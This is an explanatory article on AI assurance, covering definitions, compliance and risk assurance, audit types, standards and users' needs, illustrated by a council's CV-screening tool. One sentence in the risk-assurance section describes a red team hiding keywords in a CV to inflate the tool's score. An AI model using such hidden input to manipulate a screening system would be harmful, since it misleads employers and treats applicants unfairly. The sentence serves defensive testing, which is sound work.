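# AI Assurance: Methods, Standards and Roadmaps in Government and Industry

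## What AI assurance is

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, and reporting the results to the people who rely on it. The idea comes from accountancy, where an independent auditor examines a company's figures so that investors don't have to take the directors' word for them. Specialists in cyber security and quality management later adapted it to their own fields. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses the same wording.

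Measuring means gathering data on how a system performs in different settings, along with documents about its design and management. Evaluating means using that material to judge the system's risks, often by comparing it with a benchmark from a standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means sharing the results, which can be done through a report, a dashboard, a public statement or eventually a certificate. A developer who measures and evaluates a model thoroughly but doesn't share the results has not provided assurance.

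Suppose a city council receives thousands of job applications a year and buys a CV-screening system from a software vendor. The system scores each CV and passes the highest scorers to the council's recruiters. The vendor trained the model, and the council has never seen the training data. The council wants to know whether the system picks capable people and whether it treats applicants alike regardless of sex or ethnic background.

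Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools, including tools that score CVs. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) summarises the auditors' 296 recommendations. Many suppliers monitored accuracy and bias, but others had not tested accuracy properly, guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, or used contracts so vague that recruiters could not tell who was responsible for what.

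### The information problem and the communication problem

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, did much to make the case for AI assurance as a field of its own. Its 2021 blog post *The need for effective AI assurance* starts from the problem that regulators, developers, executives and frontline users all need to check that AI tools work as expected, but many of them lack the information or expertise to do so.

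In the post, CDEI compared AI assurance to the standards behind a supermarket ready meal. The shop and the customer rely on food safety and nutrition standards rather than testing the food themselves, and those standards are dependable only because farmers and manufacturers further up the supply chain follow standards of their own. CDEI said that an employer using an off-the-shelf recruitment tool, and the people applying through it, should likewise be able to trust it, and may need to know which data its maker trained it on. The comparison makes AI assurance look somewhat more developed than it is, because food has a settled chain of standards and inspectors, while CDEI described the AI equivalent in the same post as fragmented.

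Later that year, CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) divided the gap into two problems. The information problem is how an organisation can find out, reliably and consistently, whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is how it can then convey the evidence to others at a level of detail they can use. The council faces the information problem because it cannot check the claims in the vendor's brochure. A vendor with a good product faces the communication problem because careless competitors can make the same claims.

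This depends on a distinction between trust, which is an attitude people have towards a system, and trustworthiness, which is a property of the system itself. Applicants suffer if the council trusts a bad tool, and the council loses whatever a good tool would have saved if it refuses to use one. CDEI uses the term "justified trust" for cases where people trust a system that deserves it. The distinction also separates assurance from marketing, since a campaign that raises trust without checking the system makes misplaced trust more likely.

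### The five parts of an assurance engagement

CDEI borrowed the structure that accountants use for this kind of task. It comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes international standards for auditors. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the IAASB standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, lists five elements of an engagement, meaning a single commissioned piece of assurance work.

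Assurance requires three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner (in AI, usually "assurance provider") examines it, and the intended users make decisions based on the result. The practitioner cannot hold either of the other roles. The responsible party may hire the practitioner and may be one of the users, but not the only one. The users can all belong to the same organisation as the responsible party. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), explains that a board that wants a check on its own managers counts as a separate party from them.

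The subject matter is whatever the practitioner examines, and people must be able to identify and measure it consistently. The criteria are the benchmarks for evaluating it. IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so "the tool should be fair" would not qualify. Different criteria can lead to different conclusions about the same subject matter. In IAASB's example, one evaluator might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases.

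Evidence must be sufficient, which is a matter of quantity, and appropriate, which is a matter of relevance and reliability. A larger pile of poor evidence may not make up for its quality. Practitioners generally give more weight to what they observe directly than to what somebody tells them, and more to outside sources than to the responsible party's own. Last comes a written conclusion. For the council, the five parts might look like this:

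| Part | The council's CV-screening system |
|---|---|
| Three parties | The vendor is the responsible party, an outside audit firm is the practitioner, and the council and its applicants are the intended users |
| Subject matter | The current version of the system, with the council's settings, as it scored applicants for clerical posts from January to June |
| Criteria | Shortlisting rates for men and women, and for each ethnic group, stay within a gap fixed in advance; the system agrees with experienced recruiters at an agreed rate |
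| Evidence | Scores and outcomes for real applicants, test CVs that the auditor submits, design documents, interviews with the vendor's engineers |
| Conclusion | A signed report on whether the system met those criteria in those months |

The ICO's findings apply to two of these rows. Its auditors warned that better-than-random accuracy may not be enough to show fair treatment, so the agreed rate has to be demanding. They also found that guesses about people's gender or ethnicity are too inaccurate for monitoring bias, so the audit firm would need applicants' own answers.

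Sources differ on how strict the criteria for assurance must be. The UK government says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". IAASB is more lenient and accepts a law, a contract, an internal code of conduct or criteria written for the occasion, provided they are suitable and the users can see them. The lenient view fits AI better at present, because much of the work involves open questions about harm for which no standard exists. CDEI's *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) calls this risk assurance, as opposed to compliance assurance.

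Accountants are stricter about vocabulary than people in AI. IAASB tells practitioners not to misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review" in reports on work that falls short of an assurance engagement, such as consulting. CDEI found that people in AI were using "audit" both for a formal review of compliance and for an experiment in which a researcher submits equally good CVs under white British and South Asian names. So a buyer who hears that a tool "has had an audit" should ask for the five parts.

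### Datasets, models, systems and organisations

According to the UK government, AI assurance can examine training data, models, systems, the wider operational context or an organisation's governance. A model is the result of training, while a system is the product that people use. The government gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that contains the model GPT-4.

A good result for one of these, such as the data, does not guarantee a good result for the next, such as the model. In the government's worked example, a company has built an AI system to sift job candidates, and an outside auditor finds that the model favours people who live in a certain area. Addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so checking only that the training data had no column for ethnicity would not have revealed the problem.

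A system can be flawed even when its model is sound. The ICO's auditors found tools with a search function that let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, which no test of the scoring model would detect. A sound system can also fail because of how it is used. A vendor may have designed its product assuming that recruiters would properly review each score. But the ICO spoke with about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. If the audit firm examined the council's hiring process instead of the vendor's product, the council would become the responsible party.

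Assuring an organisation is also different from assuring its products. A vendor can train its staff, log complaints and assign responsibilities carefully, and still sell a tool that ranks people badly. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines the "scope of attestation" as the range or characteristics of the objects covered by a formal statement of this kind. Buyers should probably read the scope first.

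### Who does the checking

ISO and IEC also classify checks by the checker's interest in the thing being checked. In first-party assurance, the provider of the thing checks it. In second-party assurance, the checker has a user's interest in it, as a customer does. In third-party assurance, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the thing. These labels are easy to confuse with the three parties to an engagement, but they describe only the checker's interest.

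The vendor would be doing first-party assurance if it tested its own screening system. The council would be doing second-party assurance if it ran a trial on old applications, or asked the vendor the key questions for buyers of recruitment AI that the ICO (2024) published with its audit findings. An independent audit firm provides third-party assurance. An outside consultant who acts for the vendor and under its control is still doing first-party work by the ISO/IEC definition.

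CDEI argued that first- and second-party assurance will often fail to build justified trust, because the business interests of those involved give outsiders a reason to doubt the result. That seems right about persuading applicants, but a third party may not always learn more. The vendor's engineers can see everything, while outside providers told the UK government that they struggle to get information about the systems they assess, partly because companies worry about commercial confidentiality. The government counts first-, second- and third-party checks as AI assurance, but under IAASB's rules a vendor's check of its own product would not qualify as an assurance engagement, because the practitioner and the responsible party would be the same.

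### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also state how confident they are, at one of two levels. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then give a positive opinion that the system met the criteria in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do less work and accept a higher risk. They then word their conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the system failed to meet the criteria.

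In the council's case, an auditor giving limited assurance might rely on interviews and the vendor's summary statistics. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably want to recalculate the shortlisting rates from raw records and submit test CVs. Both levels use the same criteria and the same threshold for a material error. Even reasonable assurance does not give certainty, because auditors test samples and most of their evidence is, in the IAASB's words, "persuasive rather than conclusive".

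Vendors who guard their data can leave an auditor without enough evidence for reasonable assurance. That lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason to switch to limited assurance. If a vendor blocks access to evidence the auditor needs, the auditor cannot give a clean conclusion at either level.

### Standards, certification and accreditation

So far the council has relied on its own criteria and a single audit firm. A more formal arrangement replaces both. A standard is a way of doing something that experts agree on by consensus in a body such as ISO. Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements, typically those in a standard. When a company makes the statement about itself, ISO and IEC call it a declaration. Neither statement is in itself a legal guarantee.

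Certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation, which formally confirms that a body is competent, impartial and consistent in the testing, inspection or certification it performs. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is the UK's sole national accreditation body. As an example from outside AI, CDEI cites UKAS's accreditation of asbestos testing laboratories.

For AI, the chain would start with ISO and IEC, which publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. A certification body would examine the vendor and certify that it meets the standard, and UKAS would accredit the certification body. UKAS was still developing accreditation for this kind of certification after September 2025, when it described a project to do so. The UK government acknowledged in the same month that technical standards for AI systems, and for those assuring them, were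 still developing. It added that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. Even from a complete chain, the council would learn only that a competent body had examined how the vendor runs its AI work, not whether the tool scores CVs well.

### Why AI is harder to assure than a kettle

The TEA platform's *Understanding the Assurance Ecosystem*, a guide from a project on ethical assurance, compares an AI system with a kettle. An inspector can measure the few properties that matter in a kettle. An AI system has many, including accuracy, robustness, bias and explainability, and some of these are hard to observe or partly a matter of judgement.

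Part of the trouble is that a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data rather than having developers write it line by line. It picks up patterns that nobody intended, like the preference for a certain area, along with the intended ones. An auditor can seldom tell from the design what the system will do, and has to test it and generalise from the results. Generalising is risky because performance depends on context. A tool that ranks applicants for clerical posts sensibly may do badly with applicants for social work, or in a city with a different population, and the vendor may be selling the same model to dozens of employers.

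Updates to an AI system can make an assurance conclusion out of date. An auditor's opinion on a company's accounts does not date in the same way, because the accounts describe a year that is over. When practitioners report on a process, IAASB limits their conclusion to the period they examined, and they offer no view on whether the process will keep working. The ICO likewise called its findings on recruitment tools a "snapshot in time". Standards bodies deal with this through surveillance, repeating the checks at intervals to keep a certificate valid. That suits a factory whose products change slowly. But if a vendor retrained its model every month, the council's applicants would face twelve versions in a year, and an annual audit of the current version would test only one of them.

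## Types of assurance and how they relate

The council could check its CV-screening system in many ways. It could pay an audit firm to compare the system with a published standard, or bring together recruiters, engineers and a few past applicants to discuss what might go wrong. In April 2021, CDEI sorted the common methods into two families. Compliance assurance, like the audit, compares a system, organisation or person with an existing standard. Risk assurance, like the discussion, is an open-ended inquiry into how a system works and what harm it could do.

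### Compliance assurance

CDEI put four methods in the compliance family. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a requirement, for example that an extra qualification never lowers a candidate's score. Business and compliance audits began with accountants checking that financial statements were free of material fraud or error, and regulators now use them for tax and data protection. The other two methods are certification, such as a kitemark on a product, and accreditation, in which official bodies "check the checkers", as CDEI later put it.

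### Risk assurance

The risk family also has four methods. An impact assessment tries to anticipate how a system will affect people's health, finances or surroundings before anyone uses it. An impact evaluation examines what effects the system had once it was in use. In a bias audit, a tester submits inputs and observes the outputs to see whether the system treats some groups worse than others. Ongoing testing repeatedly probes a system for weaknesses, and it includes red teaming, in which people play an attacker or a hostile critic. Red teaming comes from defence, and CDEI linked it to research on how a devil's advocate protects against groupthink.

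For the council, an impact assessment might identify a risk that people with long gaps in their work history will lose out. An impact evaluation a year later would examine who got interviews. A red team might try to get a high score for a poor CV by hiding keywords in it.

### How the families differ

A compliance auditor determines whether a system meets a given requirement, which is a yes-or-no question. Risk assessment is more open-ended, because the assessor has to work out how the system could cause harm, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance.

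Assurance that gives a yes-or-no answer needs an unambiguous standard. According to CDEI, ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes rules for AI audits, only accepts rules that an auditor can mark as met or not met. Risk assurance doesn't need standards that precise, although looser ones help. For example, the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, gave organisations a common language for assessing privacy risks without settling every case.

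CDEI considered independent third parties essential to compliance assurance, both to set the standards and to do the checking. In risk assurance, it thought outsiders could contribute expertise or a fresh perspective but did not have to be independent. Both claims are open to dispute. A company can check its own product against a published standard and issue a declaration instead of a certificate. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, argue that risk assurance needs outsiders too. They worry that developers of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, will ignore internal findings that threaten their business when they are under competitive pressure. The need for independence probably depends more on who has to believe the result than on the type of assurance. A workshop run by the council's own recruiters could be very useful to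 the council's managers, but a rejected applicant would have good reason to doubt its conclusions.

The families also differ in who makes the difficult decisions. In compliance assurance, standards bodies and outside assessors make most of them, and the same method can then serve many customers. In risk assurance, whoever runs the exercise decides which harms matter and how much evidence is enough, so two careful assessors can examine the same tool and raise different concerns. CDEI expected larger organisations with dedicated compliance staff to find these decisions easier.

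### What goes wrong when people confuse them

CDEI argued that people were using each family for the other's purpose. They called for impact assessments to achieve compliance goals, which led to complex, burdensome work on problems that many organisations share. They also talked about audits as if these could achieve more ambitious goals than checking a system against a standard. CDEI's post gave no real example of either mistake, but both are plausible.

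CDEI suggested using compliance methods for basic quality and safety, and saving impact assessments for matters that depend on local knowledge. For example, storing CVs securely is much the same problem for every council that buys a screening tool, so one certificate could replace hundreds of long assessments. But if an auditor checks the tool against a data protection checklist, the council would be wrong to tell applicants that the audit proves software should be choosing its staff, because the auditor never looked at that question.

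CDEI's December 2021 roadmap described other, related errors. A certifier with no agreed standard to apply may give people false confidence, and so may an assessor who promises that a system will have no bad effects on society. CDEI thought such a promise could itself increase the harm, because people would stop taking care. It also warned against imposing one objective test of fairness on every use of AI, since a fair distribution of adverts is very different from a fair distribution of medical care.

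### How internal risk work feeds an external check

The families work best in sequence. CDEI recommended that developers first look for bias themselves, through red teaming and internal impact assessments, and that an outside body then test this work with a compliance method. The prospect of an outside audit also gives developers a reason to do the internal work properly.

The vendor of the screening system might start with a workshop where somebody asks about career breaks. Its engineers then submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year gap, find that the gap lowers an applicant's score by several points, and change the model. The vendor writes a requirement that limits the difference in scores, and keeps the test results. An outside auditor can then repeat the test and report whether the system meets the requirement.

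Without the workshop, the auditor might have had nothing useful to test. Performance testing can show that a system meets its requirements, but not that the requirements were right. CDEI wrote that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, not coding or testing errors. If a vendor's specification never mentioned career breaks, its tool could pass every test and still penalise parents.

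### The standards that compliance assurance needs

CDEI's April post listed four kinds of standard, each supporting a different part of compliance assurance:

- Performance and safety standards, for showing that a product meets specified requirements.
- Certification standards for systems.
- Audit standards for the information that companies report, covering what to measure and how.
- Professional standards, for accrediting the people and firms that provide assurance.

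Without audit standards, two firms could measure the council's tool differently and both report a pass. The council also couldn't easily tell which firm was competent if there were no professional standards. CDEI saw the lack of accepted standards as the main barrier to compliance assurance. ISO, IEC and others were already developing AI standards, but CDEI was not convinced that they were aiming for unambiguous, measurable ones.

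In December CDEI grouped standards by content instead. Foundational standards define terms, process standards describe good management, measurement standards set out how to calculate something, and performance standards set the threshold for an acceptable result. CDEI expected performance standards to come last, because people would have to agree on how to measure a property before they could agree on a threshold for it. The UK government kept these four groups in its 2024 introduction and added a fifth for system interfaces and architecture.

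### Methods that change families

CDEI's distinction is useful, but several methods do not fit neatly into the family it assigned them. Bias audits are the clearest case. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), published a year before CDEI's post, describes a bias audit as a narrow test of one hypothesis, such as whether a system makes more errors for one ethnic group. This is hard to reconcile with CDEI's description of bias audits as open-ended. In the 2020 report, the broad exercise is regulatory inspection, which examines whether a system and the staff and procedures around it follow the rules.

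*Examining the Black Box* gives the example of Gender Shades, a study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++. They ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through each product and counted how often it got the person's gender wrong. Error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. The measure was exact, but the study belongs to the risk family because no standard required that measure or set an acceptable error rate.

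A law can supply the measure or the limit that a bias audit lacks. Mökander and colleagues cite New York City's Local Law 144, which requires independent audits of AI systems that inform employment decisions. The city's rules specify which ratios to calculate, so the auditor no longer chooses the measure. If a law sets only the measure, somebody still has to judge whether the gap between groups is acceptable. If it also sets a limit on that gap, the bias audit becomes an ordinary compliance check.

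A management system audit is compliance work, but it can also call for open-ended judgement. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires the vendor to assess the risks of its AI. An auditor can confirm that the vendor held its risk workshops and recorded the results without judging whether the workshops missed the worst risk. A more demanding auditor would also ask whether the vendor manages risk well, which is an open question. Mökander and colleagues accept that audits of an organisation's governance will contain both kinds of work.

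In September 2025 the UK government considered certifying the processes that assurance providers use, such as risk assessment and bias audit. Such a certificate would be compliance assurance about a provider's risk assurance. The government decided that the market wasn't ready, partly because certificates might suggest a consensus on good practice that does not yet exist.

So the families are better suited to classifying pieces of work than methods. The same test on the same CVs can belong to either family, depending on whether someone set the criteria beforehand.

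There is also some doubt about whether risk assurance counts as assurance. According to DRCF's *Auditing algorithms*, a discussion paper from a forum of four UK regulators, an audit without commonly agreed standards can only provide advice. Read strictly, that would disqualify most risk assurance. Under IAASB's more lenient rule, a risk assessor who states suitable criteria in advance can still reach a conclusion that others can check, but the workshop on its own would still only provide advice.

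### From two families to a spectrum

By December 2021 CDEI had replaced the families with a spectrum of nine techniques. It ranged from impact assessment, for harms that are uncertain and hard to observe, to formal verification, for objectively measurable properties. CDEI noted that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair.

Six of the eight methods from April were on the new list. Accreditation moved to a separate discussion of how to build a profession, which makes sense because accreditation examines assurance providers rather than AI. Ongoing testing no longer had its own entry. The new list added three methods, which were risk assessment, conformity assessment (showing that a product or service meets specified requirements) and performance testing (measuring a system against benchmarks set in advance).

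The list then got shorter. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* in 2023 with eight entries, leaving out risk assessment. The UK government's 2024 introduction to AI assurance listed six: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. Certification and performance testing no longer had their own entries but were included as activities within conformity assessment. The definition of risk assessment also widened, from risks to the business carrying it out, such as reputational damage, in 2021 to include bias, privacy and misuse in 2024.

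The government dropped impact evaluation from its list of techniques and didn't replace it. It described the six techniques on the list as a sample, so it may not have meant anything by the omission. But a council that used the list as a checklist could consider possible harms carefully before launch and never check afterwards who got the jobs.

A bias audit mixes measurement with judgement, so it fits better on a spectrum than in the families. But a spectrum gives a buyer less help in deciding who should do the work. The April post had a rule for when to insist on an outsider, though it was too simple.

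### Governance, models and applications

Neither scheme specifies which part of the supply chain the council should examine. Suppose the vendor builds the next version of its tool on an LLM from a large AI developer. Faults might then originate with the developer, in the LLM or in the vendor's product. Mökander and colleagues designed their scheme for this situation, in which one company trains a model and many others adapt it. They sort audits by what the auditor examines.

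A governance audit examines the developer as an organisation. The auditors review its management and incentives, establish who is responsible for what, and document how it built the model. They need more access than the scheme's other auditors, including access to staff, internal documents and training data.

A model audit examines an LLM after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a particular product. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing how well the model performs on a range of tasks, how well it handles unexpected inputs, how easily an attacker could extract its training data, and how truthful it is. Auditors need access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes.

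An application audit examines a finished product built on an LLM. Auditors first check that the product's purpose is legal and fits the uses that the LLM's developer intended. They then study its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. They can often do this by comparing inputs with outputs, without direct access to the model.

Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors should look beyond applications, even if those are all people encounter, because some problems, such as badly chosen training data, are easier to deal with at the source. Auditing only the model would not be enough either, because what counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the country. A model auditor can therefore say little about whether a future hiring tool will discriminate unlawfully.

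The results of each audit should therefore inform the others. The model auditors might report that the LLM performs poorly on CVs in some languages. The application auditors would check whether the vendor had allowed for this, and their records of how the tool treats real applicants would go back to the developer. The governance auditors would check that the developer had a way of acting on those records.

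Mökander and colleagues would require governance audits only of the companies that develop and distribute LLMs, because it would be difficult to audit all the many scattered firms that build products on them. This is practical, but it suits recruitment poorly. The vague contracts that the ICO criticised came from suppliers of recruitment tools, and under this scheme a supplier that built on another company's LLM would not need a governance audit.

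Publications define these terms differently. DRCF uses "audit" for everything from reading a company's policies to inspecting its models. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) reserve "audit" for a check on outcomes, usually done after launch and focused on finding problems. Their definition would exclude governance audits. They prefer "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building a system and helps its makers improve it along the way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts audits into four levels by depth, the shallowest of which takes a few weeks and requires only limited access.

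Neither CDEI nor Mökander and colleagues combined the two schemes, but their definitions suggest where each method belongs:

| Method | Family | What it usually examines |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Compliance | Model, or part of an application |
| Business and compliance audit | Compliance | Governance, sometimes an application |
| Certification | Compliance | Governance for a management system, application for a product |
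| Accreditation | Compliance | None of the three: it examines the body that tests, inspects or certifies |
| Conformity assessment | Compliance | Application, sometimes governance |
| Performance testing | Compliance if the pass mark is fixed in advance, otherwise risk | Model or application |
| Risk assessment | Risk | Application, and the business that runs it |
| Impact assessment | Risk, though checking that someone carried out a required assessment is compliance | Application |
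| Bias audit | Risk, until a law or standard fixes the measure and the limit | Model or application |
| Impact evaluation | Risk | Application |
| Ongoing testing, including red teaming | Risk | Model or application |

Most of the risk methods examine applications, which suits the council, because it knows its jobs and applicants better than the vendor does. None of them focuses on how the vendor runs itself. If the vendor paid its engineers a bonus for releasing updates quickly, a compliance auditor would notice only if a standard covered bonuses, and a team testing the tool might never hear about the bonus. To find out, the council would have to ask for a governance audit that includes some open-ended questions.

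## How user needs decide which assurance is chosen

A council will pay for a governance audit only if someone there needs to know how the vendor runs itself. A recruiter who works with the scores every day instead needs to know when to overrule them. CDEI's *User needs for AI assurance* (2021) groups the people who rely on assurance into six roles. Most of these roles require people to find something out and then convince someone else of it.

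| Role | What they must find out | What they must show, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | Whether organisations use AI lawfully and responsibly, without rules that hold back growth | Little directly; their part is to shape the assurance market |
| Regulators | Whether AI systems in their area comply with their rules | What compliance requires, to the organisations they regulate |
| Executives | Whether a system meets minimum standards, what risks it carries and whether to adopt it at all | Compliance and risk management, to regulators, boards, frontline users and affected people |
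| Developers | Whether their own work is compliant and responsible | Compliance, to regulators, executives, frontline users and affected people |
| Frontline users | Enough about a system's compliance to use it with confidence | Compliance, to affected people |
| Affected individuals | Enough about AI's part in decisions about them to exercise their rights | Nothing |

In the council's case, the vendor is the developer, the chief executive is the executive and the recruiters are the frontline users. CDEI called this a simplified model because one organisation can hold several roles. Central government, for example, makes AI policy but also buys, builds and uses AI.

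Evidence can fail to reach the people who need it. Recruiters can't inspect the model, yet applicants will ask them whether the tool is fair. If the vendor sends the chief executive a long technical report, and the chief executive tells recruiters only that somebody has checked the tool, the recruiters have nothing useful to tell applicants.

### Buyers, insurers and investors

Some people who now ask for assurance don't appear among CDEI's six roles. The UK technology trade association techUK reported in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors require assurance evidence before they commit money, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. It gave no figures, so it's hard to tell how common these practices are.

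A procurement team has to compare vendors before it has used their products, so it needs evidence that is comparable across vendors. It also has leverage that most users lack, because it can refuse to buy unless the vendor shares test results and agrees to later audits. An investor probably cares more about whether a lawsuit or ban could ruin the vendor, which depends on how the company is managed as well as on its current product.

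An insurer has to price what might go wrong. According to techUK's *Understanding AI insurance and the role it plays in AI assurance*, insurers look at the type of system, the decisions it makes, the harm it could do and the safeguards around it. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* reports an argument from Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, that nobody can price a model meaningfully without an independent evaluation. Insurers who can't get one may charge everybody more to cover their uncertainty.

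The Geneva Association surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six countries and found high demand for AI cover, but it warned of adverse selection, in which the customers keenest to buy insurance are the ones most likely to claim (Carrier Management, 2025). An independent audit could help an insurer tell careful customers from careless ones. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls for policies to bring them back.

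Even a well-informed insurer would not protect the council's applicants very well. Insurance will mainly address legal liability, according to *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, a report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, academics and campaigners. The insurer pays nothing if the tool unfairly rejects someone who never finds out and never sues.

### Six questions for choosing a method

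MITRE (2025), a US non-profit that advises the federal government, has a protocol for discovering the risks of an AI system. Once analysts understand how the system works, their first step in identifying risks is to ask stakeholders what assurance they need. CDEI's later advice, and what companies told it about their own practice, suggest six questions for getting from such a need to a method:

1. What claim does the user need to check? "The tool is accurate" is too vague. "The tool shortlists men and women for clerical jobs at similar rates" is specific enough to point to a bias audit.
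2. Who has to believe the answer? CDEI argued that justified trust depends on criteria that the user has chosen or at least agreed to.
3. How serious would an error be, and who would suffer from it? The UK government suggests a smaller range of techniques for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones.
4. What access can the assurance provider get? Someone who sees only inputs and outputs can still run a bias audit, but can't check how the vendor chose its training data.
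5. How independent must the provider be? The more reason the audience has to doubt the vendor's motives, the stronger the case for an outsider.
6. What may it cost, in money and in time?

A supplier's accuracy figure may not cover everyone the buyer will use the system on. DSIT's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) gives the example of an employer that wants software to transcribe interviews. The supplier says that the software gets 97% of words right for native English speakers, but the employer also interviews non-native speakers, so the supplier tests it on recordings of both. It scores 95%, which beats the employer's benchmark of 90% for a human transcriber, and the employer buys it.

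DSIT presents this as good practice, but the employer may still have checked the wrong claim. Suppose native speakers said four-fifths of the words in the test, and the software got 97% of those right. Its accuracy for non-native speakers would then have been only 87%, below the human benchmark. An employer worried about non-native speakers needs a separate accuracy figure for them.

Cost comes last so that the budget doesn't determine which claim is checked, though it can still rule out methods. According to the UK government, approval under the Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of IT products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the price. A buyer who can't afford a check would usually do better to narrow the claim, perhaps to one type of job, than to accept a superficial check of the original claim.

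### Four users of the same screening tool

The vendor needs to show dozens of customers that its tool works and doesn't discriminate. Internal testing is the cheapest way to find faults because the vendor's engineers have full access to the tool. But customers have reason to doubt the vendor's own results, so it also needs an independent bias audit, whose cost it can spread across all its sales.

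In another of DSIT's examples, the supplier of a CV-scoring tool gives a buyer a bias audit covering sex, ethnicity, age and disability. The audit finds that the tool may disadvantage disabled and neurodivergent applicants. The buyer goes ahead, but people who declare a disability get a manual review instead of a score, and the supplier promises a new audit every six months. The buyer tells applicants about the manual review, but it only protects those willing to tell a prospective employer about a disability.

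The council's chief executive needs to know whether the council should use this tool for these jobs at all, which the vendor's audit can't establish. DSIT recommends an impact assessment before buying. The buyer should then ask suppliers for evidence such as bias audits, performance tests and model cards, which are standardised summaries of key facts about a model. The council can also produce evidence that the vendor lacks by running the tool on its own past applications. Councillors or the ICO may question the decision later, so the chief executive needs a written record of it. One council probably can't afford a full audit of the vendor.

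The recruiter needs to know what a score of 62 means and which CVs the tool tends to misjudge. They could learn both from a one-page summary of the test results and an afternoon spent scoring real CVs by hand and comparing the results with the tool's, but not from a certificate. This costs little and doesn't need an outsider, because it is the recruiter who has to be convinced. It only helps applicants if the recruiter then has time to review the scores properly.

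A rejected applicant wants to know whether the tool assessed their application fairly, and how to challenge the result. A bias audit can't show this, because it compares groups. A tool can shortlist men and women at equal rates and still misread one person's career break. CDEI gave the fairness of an individual decision as an example of a question that rules can't settle and that needs judgement. So the applicant needs an explanation, and a review by a person with the power to change the decision, preferably someone other than the recruiter who relied on the score. The applicant has no access to the system and can't pay for an audit, so someone else has to provide the explanation and review.

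### Where users' interests conflict

CDEI's post described two tensions between users, one of which is between reducing risk and encouraging innovation. A vendor that spends six months on audits may lose customers to a faster rival, while a regulator may get the blame if a tool discriminates. CDEI's ideal was assurance that gives both developers and buyers more confidence, and so leads to wider and safer use of AI. That is harder to achieve when a check is expensive or reveals a fault that would delay the launch.

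In its December 2021 roadmap, CDEI suggested balancing the costs of mistrust, misplaced trust and assurance. This is difficult because those costs fall on different people. The vendor or the council pays for any audit, while applicants bear much of the harm from misplaced trust and have no say in how much anyone spends on checking.

The other tension is about who answers for bad decisions. Developers may say that executives are responsible for using a tool correctly, while executives may say that developers are responsible for making it work. Both may be responsible, but CDEI said in 2021 that regulators had not yet given the guidance needed to resolve this. The problem is especially common in AI because executives often buy systems instead of building them.

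CDEI's *Industry temperature check* (2022) reports that recruitment companies that bought AI tools often had little expertise of their own and might assume the supplier had done the necessary checks. Many people in the sector said they hadn't known they might have to monitor the tools themselves.

Assurance can ease this tension if the vendor shows how the tool scores CVs under stated conditions, and the council shows that it keeps to those conditions and trains its recruiters. DSIT advises buyers to have a governance framework that names who is accountable for the system. Some failures will still have two causes, such as a slightly unreliable score and a recruiter who accepts it a little too readily.

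### What the public wants

*Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (Thinks Insight & Strategy, 2024) reports on online focus groups with 35 people from across the UK. Participants cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They wanted an independent body with technical expertise, and distrusted developers' checks on their own products because developers want to make a profit. Few wanted details, and most were satisfied with a certificate, similar to the British Lion mark on eggs. However, a certificate did not overcome their worries about uses that felt dangerous, such as self-driving cars.

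The researchers also tested how people reacted to the names of assurance methods. "Risk assessment", "safety testing" and "legally compliant" reassured them, while "bias audit", "compliance audit" and "conformity assessment" sounded like jargon. Most participants struggled to see how technology could produce unfair outcomes in, say, a job application. This is a problem for the council because a bias audit is one of the most relevant checks on its tool. But the study's 35 participants can't represent the country, and recruitment was not among the four uses of AI that the researchers asked about in detail.

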